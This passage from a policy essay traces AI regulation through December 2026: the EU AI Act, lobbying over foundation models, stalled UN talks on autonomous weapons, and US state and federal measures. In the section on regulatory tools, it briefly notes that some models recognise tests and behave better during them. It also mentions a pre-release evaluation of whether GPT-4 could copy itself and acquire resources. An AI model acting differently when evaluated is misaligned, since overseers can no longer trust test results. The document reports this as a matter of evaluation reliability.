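The draft AI Act of April 2021 replaced the two-part test with a list of uses. It would ban a few practices and impose the heaviest duties on listed high-risk uses, including software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Most other AI would face no new duties.

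This was a much better design than a law on robots would have been, because software that unfairly rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether or not it has a body. The difficulty of defining AI, which had worried the Stanford panel, also mattered less because most AI was subject to no new duties.

### Why general-purpose models escaped the draft

The draft's weakness was its reliance on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its developer specified. This works for software sold to screen job applicants, but it works badly for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released to selected customers in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its draft. GPT-3 could summarise a job application, write a poem or answer a medical question, and OpenAI did not sell it for any one of them.

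A small firm that used GPT-3 to build a tool for ranking job applicants would have been responsible for the high-risk system. It would have had to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not change. OpenAI, which could do both, would have had almost no duties. OQ, the German woman refused a loan, had faced a similar split in responsibility between her lender and SCHUFA.

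National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed stating that general-purpose systems did not fall under the act merely because someone might use them for a high-risk purpose. France, which chaired next, proposed nearly the opposite in May 2022, with duties for the developers of such systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later.

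ChatGPT made it urgent to decide how to regulate "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. In June 2023 Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version of the AI Act that gave developers of these models specific duties. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

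### The lobbying over models

OpenAI began lobbying before ChatGPT was public. Time magazine reported in June 2023, based on documents from the Commission, that the company had repeatedly urged officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. OpenAI wrote in a September 2022 paper that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment that could have put many text and image generators in the high-risk category. The version Parliament approved did not contain that wording. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its views.

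Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI in risky ways rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. The argument has some merit, because only the company using a model knows whether the model is ranking job applicants or writing poems. But their proposal would have given the small firm in the example above duties it could not perform, because Microsoft and Google would have kept the information it needed.

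In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the act, though he soon said it had no plans to leave. He could consistently want regulation and dislike a particular law, but the Senate had no bill to create such an agency, while the EU was about to impose real duties on his company.

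European companies lobbied too. In June 2023 executives from more than 150 of them, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed a letter warning that Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped organise the letter. He was by then an adviser to Mistral, a new French AI company in which he held shares. In November France, Germany and Italy nearly caused the negotiations to fail by opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

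The three governments lost most of that argument. Under the deal reached on 8 December 2023, all developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach that number.

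The lobbying probably helped keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, as OpenAI had wanted in 2022, but the law still covers them. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, which goes further than the capability demonstrations Altman proposed in 2015.

### What applies in December 2026

The act took effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

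Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot also began that month, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

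The high-risk rules, the core of the original plan, still do not apply. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and the Council agreed in May to postpone them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. According to the law firm Cooley, the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

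The official reason for the postponement was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. The act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but leaves engineers to work out how to measure that for each kind of product. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards in 2025 but did not. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the postponement should give companies access to the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

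The same package simplified compliance for smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). It also made it easier to use personal data to detect bias and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Politicians defended the package as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, which suggests that missing standards were not the only reason for it.

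Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. She has a point, because a delay doesn't correct a bad requirement. But if the requirements are good, the delay leaves people without their protection for longer. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so someone in OQ's position must wait at least another year and rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

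### What survived from 2017

| Request in 2017 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directive on liability for robots | Never proposed. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but a revised product liability directive covers software |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No EU scheme for AI or robots |
| Register of advanced robots | Replaced by a database of high-risk AI systems; most registration duties postponed to December 2027 |
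| European agency | No separate agency; the Commission opened an AI Office in 2024 |
| "Black box" recorders | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, postponed |
| Kill switches | A way for people to stop a high-risk system, postponed |
| Robots recognisable as robots | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI |
| Code of conduct for robotics engineers | Not adopted as written; the Commission's experts published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 |
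| Electronic persons | Abandoned |

The revised liability directive comes closest to what Delvaux wanted. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and it can presume a defect if the case is so technically complex that the victim would struggle to prove one. This would help the resident whom the care robot dropped. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, almost ten years after Parliament's vote.

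It is hard to say how much the resolution contributed to any of this. Some of the ideas, such as record-keeping and human control, were common in other proposals. Von der Leyen's 2019 promise had a more direct effect on the AI Act.

### Was Europe late, or early about the wrong thing?

In 2017 Parliament acted early, but it focused on the wrong problem. It asked for a directive on liability for robots, and robots that learn and act by themselves in people's homes have spread much more slowly than chatbots. If the Commission had proposed the directive at once, Europe might have had a liability law for robots by about 2021. That law would have helped people injured by machines, but it would have done very little about ChatGPT.

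The European Commission's 2021 draft came early, and its targets were closer to the right ones than Parliament's had been in 2017. The Commission correctly recognized that hiring software and credit scores could harm people, though some of that harm had already happened. It overlooked general-purpose models, with less excuse than Parliament had in 2017, because GPT-3 was already on sale. When the duties on such models began, ChatGPT had been available for more than two and a half years. Those duties came after the models were entrenched, but not necessarily too late to prevent the loss of control that worried Musk.

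The early start still helped. When ChatGPT appeared, Parliament and the Council were still considering the bill, so they could correct the mistake in the draft fairly easily by adding a chapter. The new rules entered into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release. A separate law on models, begun in 2023, would probably have taken longer, since the act as a whole took 39 months from proposal to entry into force.

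However, starting early did not mean that the rest of the law applied early. The rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission had been planning since 2020, will not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest, while the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late in the process, have applied for more than a year. The Commission knew what it wanted to regulate, but turning general duties into tests that an engineer could carry out took longer than expected.

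That work needed technical staff, and so did noticing GPT-3, so the agency was probably the most useful of Parliament's 2017 requests to act on quickly. Members wanted it to concentrate on robots, so it might have overlooked language models at first. But an agency can change what it studies without a new law, and by 2021 the agency's experts could have told the Commission that its draft left out the most important models.

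## Why talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, almost three years before the European Parliament asked for a law on robots. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Few armies had such weapons then, apart from some defensive guns and a few missiles and drones, so governments had an unusually good chance to agree on rules before the weapons spread. This makes the talks probably the best test of whether starting early is enough. By December 2026, governments had adopted eleven non-binding principles but no treaty.

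### From Star Wars to killer robots

The American military had paid for most AI research since about 1960, but it did not tie that research to specific products until the 1980s. *Computing, research, and war* describes the $600 million Strategic Computing Program of 1983, whose managers wanted a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. That year President Reagan also proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a shield against nuclear missiles that would have left computers only minutes to react.

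Some computer scientists objected. Jon Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his writings from the time, including a June 1985 article in The Atlantic where he said software would be a serious problem for the missile shield. Signatories of UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) refused funding from the programme, which they expected to speed up the arms race. Their boycott could keep some researchers out of one American programme, but it could not restrict what other governments built.

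Chesterman dates the campaign for international rules to about 2009, when academics including Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring designers to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or define "appropriate".

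In April 2013, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Their first meeting on the subject came only 18 months after *Losing Humanity*, so a slow start does not explain the lack of a treaty.

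AI researchers joined the debate on 28 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute released its open letter on autonomous weapons. The letter had about 1,500 signatures that day and soon more than 17,000, according to *Ban killer robots before they become weapons of mass destruction*. *The 2015 Open Letter in Autonomous Weapons* gives a later count of 4,502 AI and robotics researchers and over 26,000 other people. The signatories wanted "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and expected such weapons to be feasible within years, not decades. Governments could act on this warning much more easily than on Musk's or Altman's because it concerned a particular kind of weapon, gave a short timescale and asked for something diplomats were already discussing.

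The campaigners may have chosen the wrong argument. *Losing Humanity* warned that a robot might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Stuart Russell, who took part in the Geneva debate, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he has come to see the focus on accidental targeting as "a strategic mistake". Supporters of the weapons could easily answer that better software would eventually make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. Russell has elsewhere stressed the danger of scale, because a small group could launch a million cheap drones without a million people to fly them. Better software increases that danger.

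### How one government can stop a treaty

The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal. In Geneva, Russia or the United States can block the agenda, the mandate for negotiations or any wording in the final text on its own. In the EU, by contrast, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023, they needed at least one more government to block the AI Act in the Council.

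States developing autonomous weapons have freely used their power to block a treaty. Chesterman observes that governments have tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they become more able to deploy the weapons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) correctly judged that a ban was unlikely in the near term because key states opposed it.

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. The argument that existing law already covers AI has some force here, since an army that releases a drone unable to tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law. But the law does not specify how much a commander must know about a target before a machine strikes it. The Straits Times'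 *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Red Cross thinks existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Enforcement is also much weaker than in the European data protection cases, where a woman refused a loan could complain to a regulator. Victims of an unlawful attack usually have no comparable body to turn to.

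Distrust is another reason for the opposition. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), several great powers have repeated that if they do not develop autonomous weapons, others will. Inspectors could do little to reassure them, because a drone that needs a human operator may look identical to one that does not. An army could also remove the need for an operator with a software update.

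Governments have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is either, partly because it is hard to define. Since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, can search for enemy radars and dive onto them without further orders. A broad definition would cover equipment that navies depend on, while a narrow one might miss most of the weapons armies want to build.

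Some governments have also chosen definitions that suit them. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little. British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's intent, and a House of Lords committee complained the same year that this definition was out of step with those of other governments. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) accuses certain actors of confusing the definition for political ends. It suggests starting from a basic definition and refining it for each purpose, since no single wording is likely to satisfy everyone.

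A better definition of autonomous weapons would probably not have led to a treaty. The EU passed its AI Act despite long arguments over the meaning of "AI", because enough governments wanted a law. In Geneva, opponents did not want a treaty under any definition, and the argument over definitions gave them a respectable way to delay one.

### The eleven principles of 2019

The convention's experts agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019. The member states endorsed all eleven that November. Like the OECD's 2019 AI principles, they are not legally binding.

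In the firmest principles from the talks, governments agreed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because a machine cannot be held accountable, and that the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. They also agreed that states must check whether a new weapon would be lawful, a duty most states already had under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

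The wording is softer where the principles go beyond existing law. Governments "should" assess risks during design and testing, and consider protection against hackers and the risk of terrorists obtaining the weapons. Under the principle added in 2019, interaction between people and machines should ensure that the weapons comply with the law. But this interaction can take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could argue that careful programming before a battle is enough.

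The principles do not ban any weapon or require states to report what they build. They also do not require that a person approve each target or be able to call off an attack. An army could use drones that choose their own human targets and still claim to follow all eleven principles, if its lawyers had approved the weapon and a commander was answerable for it. In one principle, governments even agreed to consider how autonomous weapons might help armies obey the law. In another, they called the convention an appropriate framework for the subject, which suited any government that wanted to keep its veto.

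### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

A ban can pass under a consensus rule. On 13 October 1995, members of the same convention adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons by consensus, and it took effect in 1998. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, when no army was using such lasers widely. The United States resisted a ban for years and was developing its own laser weapons, while a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The US government changed its policy only weeks before the protocol was adopted.

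Blinding lasers were much easier to define than autonomous weapons. The protocol bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. It defines the weapon by the injury its designers intended, so diplomats did not have to agree on how the device worked. Armies could keep the lasers they valued most, such as those that measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident.

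States gave up little by banning blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and every army had to fear that its own troops and pilots would be blinded. Autonomy is far more useful to armies. A drone that can finish an attack alone still works when jamming cuts the link to its pilot, which has happened constantly in Ukraine. Software can also react to incoming missiles faster than a person can.

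A laser attack would leave blinded soldiers as evidence, but the victims of a drone cannot tell whether a person or a program chose them. Public disgust also helped the ban on blinding lasers, but it has been less consistent for autonomous weapons. Chesterman writes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons out of sympathy with its defence against Russia.

Military value was probably the most important of these differences. The United States worked on blinding lasers before abandoning them, so a country with a weapons programme would not necessarily oppose a ban forever. A narrower proposal might have made the case of autonomous weapons more like that of lasers. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Governments might have accepted this more readily in 2014,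 before small drones became so important in war, but the same states were already wary of any binding rule.

### The missed deadline of 2026

In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The convention's members set a weaker goal that November. Their experts were to formulate elements of an "instrument", binding or not, in time for a review conference in 2026.

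The experts finished their text in September. American and Russian delegates made many changes during about 15 hours of closed talks at the end, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The two countries' delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The final text no longer required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, or a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The American military had reportedly already used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran.

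Most governments still wanted more, and on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had just proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft in 2027.

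The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain had declined to join 50 states, including France and Germany, in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian. But a Human Rights Watch campaigner told Reuters that by the eve of the conference, France, Germany and Britain favoured negotiations that left open the legal form of any agreement.

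The conference opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way in stages. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on the last night, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to these words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

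States adopted this version before dawn on 21 November. Their experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and only then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who found the result disappointing but thought it "could have been much worse". Thöni has a small point, because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than just its elements. But states took three years to make that change, and Russia and the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028.

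Some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Governments did this with landmines after the convention's members agreed only on partial restrictions in 1996. Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban, and they finished it the following year. Russia, China and the United States never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that felt threatened by Russia began to leave. About 100 states could probably write a treaty on autonomous weapons fairly quickly if they did not need Russian and American consent. Such a treaty would put pressure on other governments but would not bind the countries whose weapons prompted the talks.

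## Did waiting make AI harder to regulate?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have been easier to agree in 2014 than in 2026, because armies have since learned how useful small drones are. According to Collingridge's dilemma, delay makes a technology harder to control in this way but also lets regulators learn more about it. Both predictions can be checked roughly against the record of commercial AI, but no country regulated advanced AI in 2016, so nobody can directly compare the results of regulating early with those of waiting.

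### What regulators learned after 2020

Current rules for the most powerful models rely on two tools that hardly existed in 2016. One is a threshold for training computation, the number of calculations used to train a model, which the EU sets at 10<sup>25</sup> and California at 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, the estimate is about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly a thirtieth of the EU's threshold. A company can make this estimate before training starts, so a regulator can identify a model before anyone knows what it can do.

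In 2016 there was little reason to choose this measure. The best early evidence for it came in January 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that language models became steadily better at predicting text as computation increased. Before that, a threshold could easily have picked out the wrong systems. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that could only play Go, used about as much computation as GPT-3, within a factor of two or so. A threshold written in 2018 to cover the largest training runs would have included AlphaGo Zero but not GPT-2, which used far less computation.

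The other tool is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. In 2016 no system was general enough for most such tests. In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, METR (then under another name) tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computers, and found that it could not. Governments then adopted the method. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company, agreed to give the US Commerce Department early versions of their models to test before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

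Neither tool is very reliable. A small model trained to imitate a larger one can be powerful without reaching the threshold, and some models recognise tests and behave better during them. But both are much better than the undefined "checkpoint" in Altman's 2015 proposal.

Defenders of waiting can fairly claim that a detailed law on advanced AI in 2016 would have lacked what researchers have since learned about computation and testing. That does not mean governments had to wait for this knowledge. Researchers gained it by building larger models, and a duty to report on those models would not have stopped them, though Joy's proposal to give up whole fields of research would have. The knowledge gained since 2020 is therefore a good argument against strict early rules, but not against light ones. Governments also did little of this research themselves. Britain set up the first state institute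 for testing advanced models in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

### China's early rules on generated content

China regulated AI-generated content early. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The rules required providers to label such content and tell users it was synthetic. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and Neuillé (2025) argues in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that ChatGPT made the rules inadequate and even their terminology obsolete. New measures, this time on "generative AI", took effect on 15 August 2023.

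The term did become outdated quickly, but Neuillé overstates how badly the rules failed. The rules listed question-and-answer dialogue as a covered service, so they applied to chatbots from the start. The regulator kept them in force, and the 2023 measures refer providers back to them for labelling. Those measures mainly added fuller duties, for example on where training data came from.

China therefore suffered little from regulating before it understood the technology, because it could revise its rules in less than nine months. But other governments would struggle to copy this. The Cyberspace Administration can issue rules without a vote in parliament, and it uses them partly for political censorship. The EU needed longer than nine months just to negotiate its position on general-purpose models.

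### The industry in 2016 and 2026

AI companies have become much richer. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in December 2015, and the nonprofit eventually received about $130 million in donations. In September 2026, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic, founded in 2021, had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its prospectus, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Stanford's AI Index put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, more than 13 times the 2014 figure.

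AI developers also spend much more on politics now. OpenAI reported $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models. A legislator who wanted to regulate AI developers in 2016 faced no comparable political spending.

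The AI industry was already powerful in 2016. Alphabet, which owned Google and DeepMind, was worth more than $500 billion and spent about $15 million on federal lobbying that year. Over 500 million people used Google Translate. A broad law on narrow AI would have faced rich opponents even then, but a reporting duty for a few laboratories would probably have faced much weaker ones, so delay seems to have hurt the chances of passing that kind of rule most.

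Public dependence on AI has also grown, though it is hard to measure. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, but many of them could presumably manage without it. Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI was a small test. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. More people also used tools to get around the block. This suggests that people did depend on ChatGPT at the time, but only to a limited extent. A similar block would probably do more damage now that companies have built AI into their work.

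AI has become easier to control in one respect. Clark's 2018 point that AI ran on ordinary computers no longer holds for the most advanced models. Training them now takes data centres that cost billions of dollars, which only a few companies can afford, so a regulator knows whom to inspect. Inspection does not help once a developer has published a model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

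The US government has shown that it can still restrain leading AI developers, even though they are entrenched. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They had to use a law meant for exports because Congress had not given them a better one.

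### The fight over state laws

In the United States, much of the argument since 2025 has been about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. State legislatures had acted while Congress had not, and the companies and the Trump administration wanted to stop the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Farmer's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* reports that Congress considered a moratorium twice that year without passing one.

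Republicans were divided. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, generally supported Trump's AI plans, but told a meeting in Washington that he would intervene "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". He also said that AI companies had "more money than any companies in the history of the world", according to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI*.

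Trump then tried to achieve by executive order what Congress had refused. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on 11 December, relies on lawsuits and money because a president cannot repeal a state law. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with onerous laws would lose some federal broadband funding, and agencies were to consider making other grants conditional on a promise not to enforce those laws.

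The order criticised one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Colorado repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, with a new deadline of January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The order may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the law once, months before Trump signed the order.

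In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Trump's order had exempted state child safety laws from the federal legislation it directed officials to draft, but not from lawsuits.

In 2026 the White House proposed legislation that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In June Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it offered much more in return. It would put a duty of care on AI companies and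 let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

Waiting did not create this dispute. Senators were already divided over state powers in 2017, when they considered driverless cars and the industry was far smaller. But the car bills would have replaced state rules with some federal ones, while the 2025 moratorium would have put little in their place. Because Congress waited, states passed laws, and companies that dislike following many different laws now have a reason to accept a federal one. Collingridge's dilemma does not predict this effect. The Senate draft suggests that legislators can demand concessions in return for a federal law.

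### Is there a regulatory debt?

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the problems caused by waiting built up outside AI. They borrow the idea of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 to explain to his boss why his team kept rewriting its code. Taking shortcuts lets programmers deliver a product sooner, but each new feature then takes more work to add, until they have to stop and rebuild. A government similarly takes on "regulatory debt" when it applies laws written for other purposes and industries to new technologies instead of writing suitable ones.

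Some argue that AI developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, rent computing power from cloud companies, and reach the public through search engines, browsers and app stores. They say Congress never properly regulated those markets, which became concentrated, secretive and dependent on surveillance, and that a law covering only a few AI developers would leave the markets as they are. They want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety tests, transparency, competition and data.

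Ramzanali and Lenhart's best example is Demis Hassabis's proposal in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry regulate itself through a body like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, praised the proposal by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, although Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. An AI version would have no comparable body of law to enforce and no such agency to supervise it.

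Italy's case suggests that missing laws made AI harder to regulate in the United States. Italy's regulator could act against ChatGPT within four months because the GDPR already existed, and no American regulator had a comparable law. But missing data and competition laws were probably not the main obstacle, because Europe also had difficulty regulating AI. It had a strong data protection law and, from 2022, a law on dominant digital platforms, yet it left general-purpose models out of the first draft of its AI Act and had to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. Better data and competition law would probably have given American regulators more legal tools, but they would still have needed to work out how to test a model.

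The metaphor also understates how well old laws can work. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under their laws on unfair and deceptive business practices. They accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The states did not need a new statute to sue, though it is not yet clear how far the existing laws reach.

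### Which rules bind in December 2026

Some American states now have binding laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon go further by requiring developers to hire independent auditors. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws (StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026)).

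The federal government has preferred soft law. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

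The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

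| Measure | What developers do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois audit law | Hire independent auditors | Yes, but not yet in effect |
| White House accord | Form safety teams, hire auditors, adopt controls, arrange board reviews | No |
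| Federal testing before release | Share early versions of models | No |

The binding laws are fairly weak. California's SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of OpenAI's reported valuation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. He signed SB 53 a year later. This is reasonable evidence that the industry's power affects what a law contains more than whether one passes.

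Federal testing also produces little public information. The government's framework for reviewing advanced models is voluntary and confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). American officials can now see advanced models before release, which is close to what Altman wanted in 2015. But this access depends on the companies' consent, which a company could presumably withdraw.

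### Recombinant DNA and data protection

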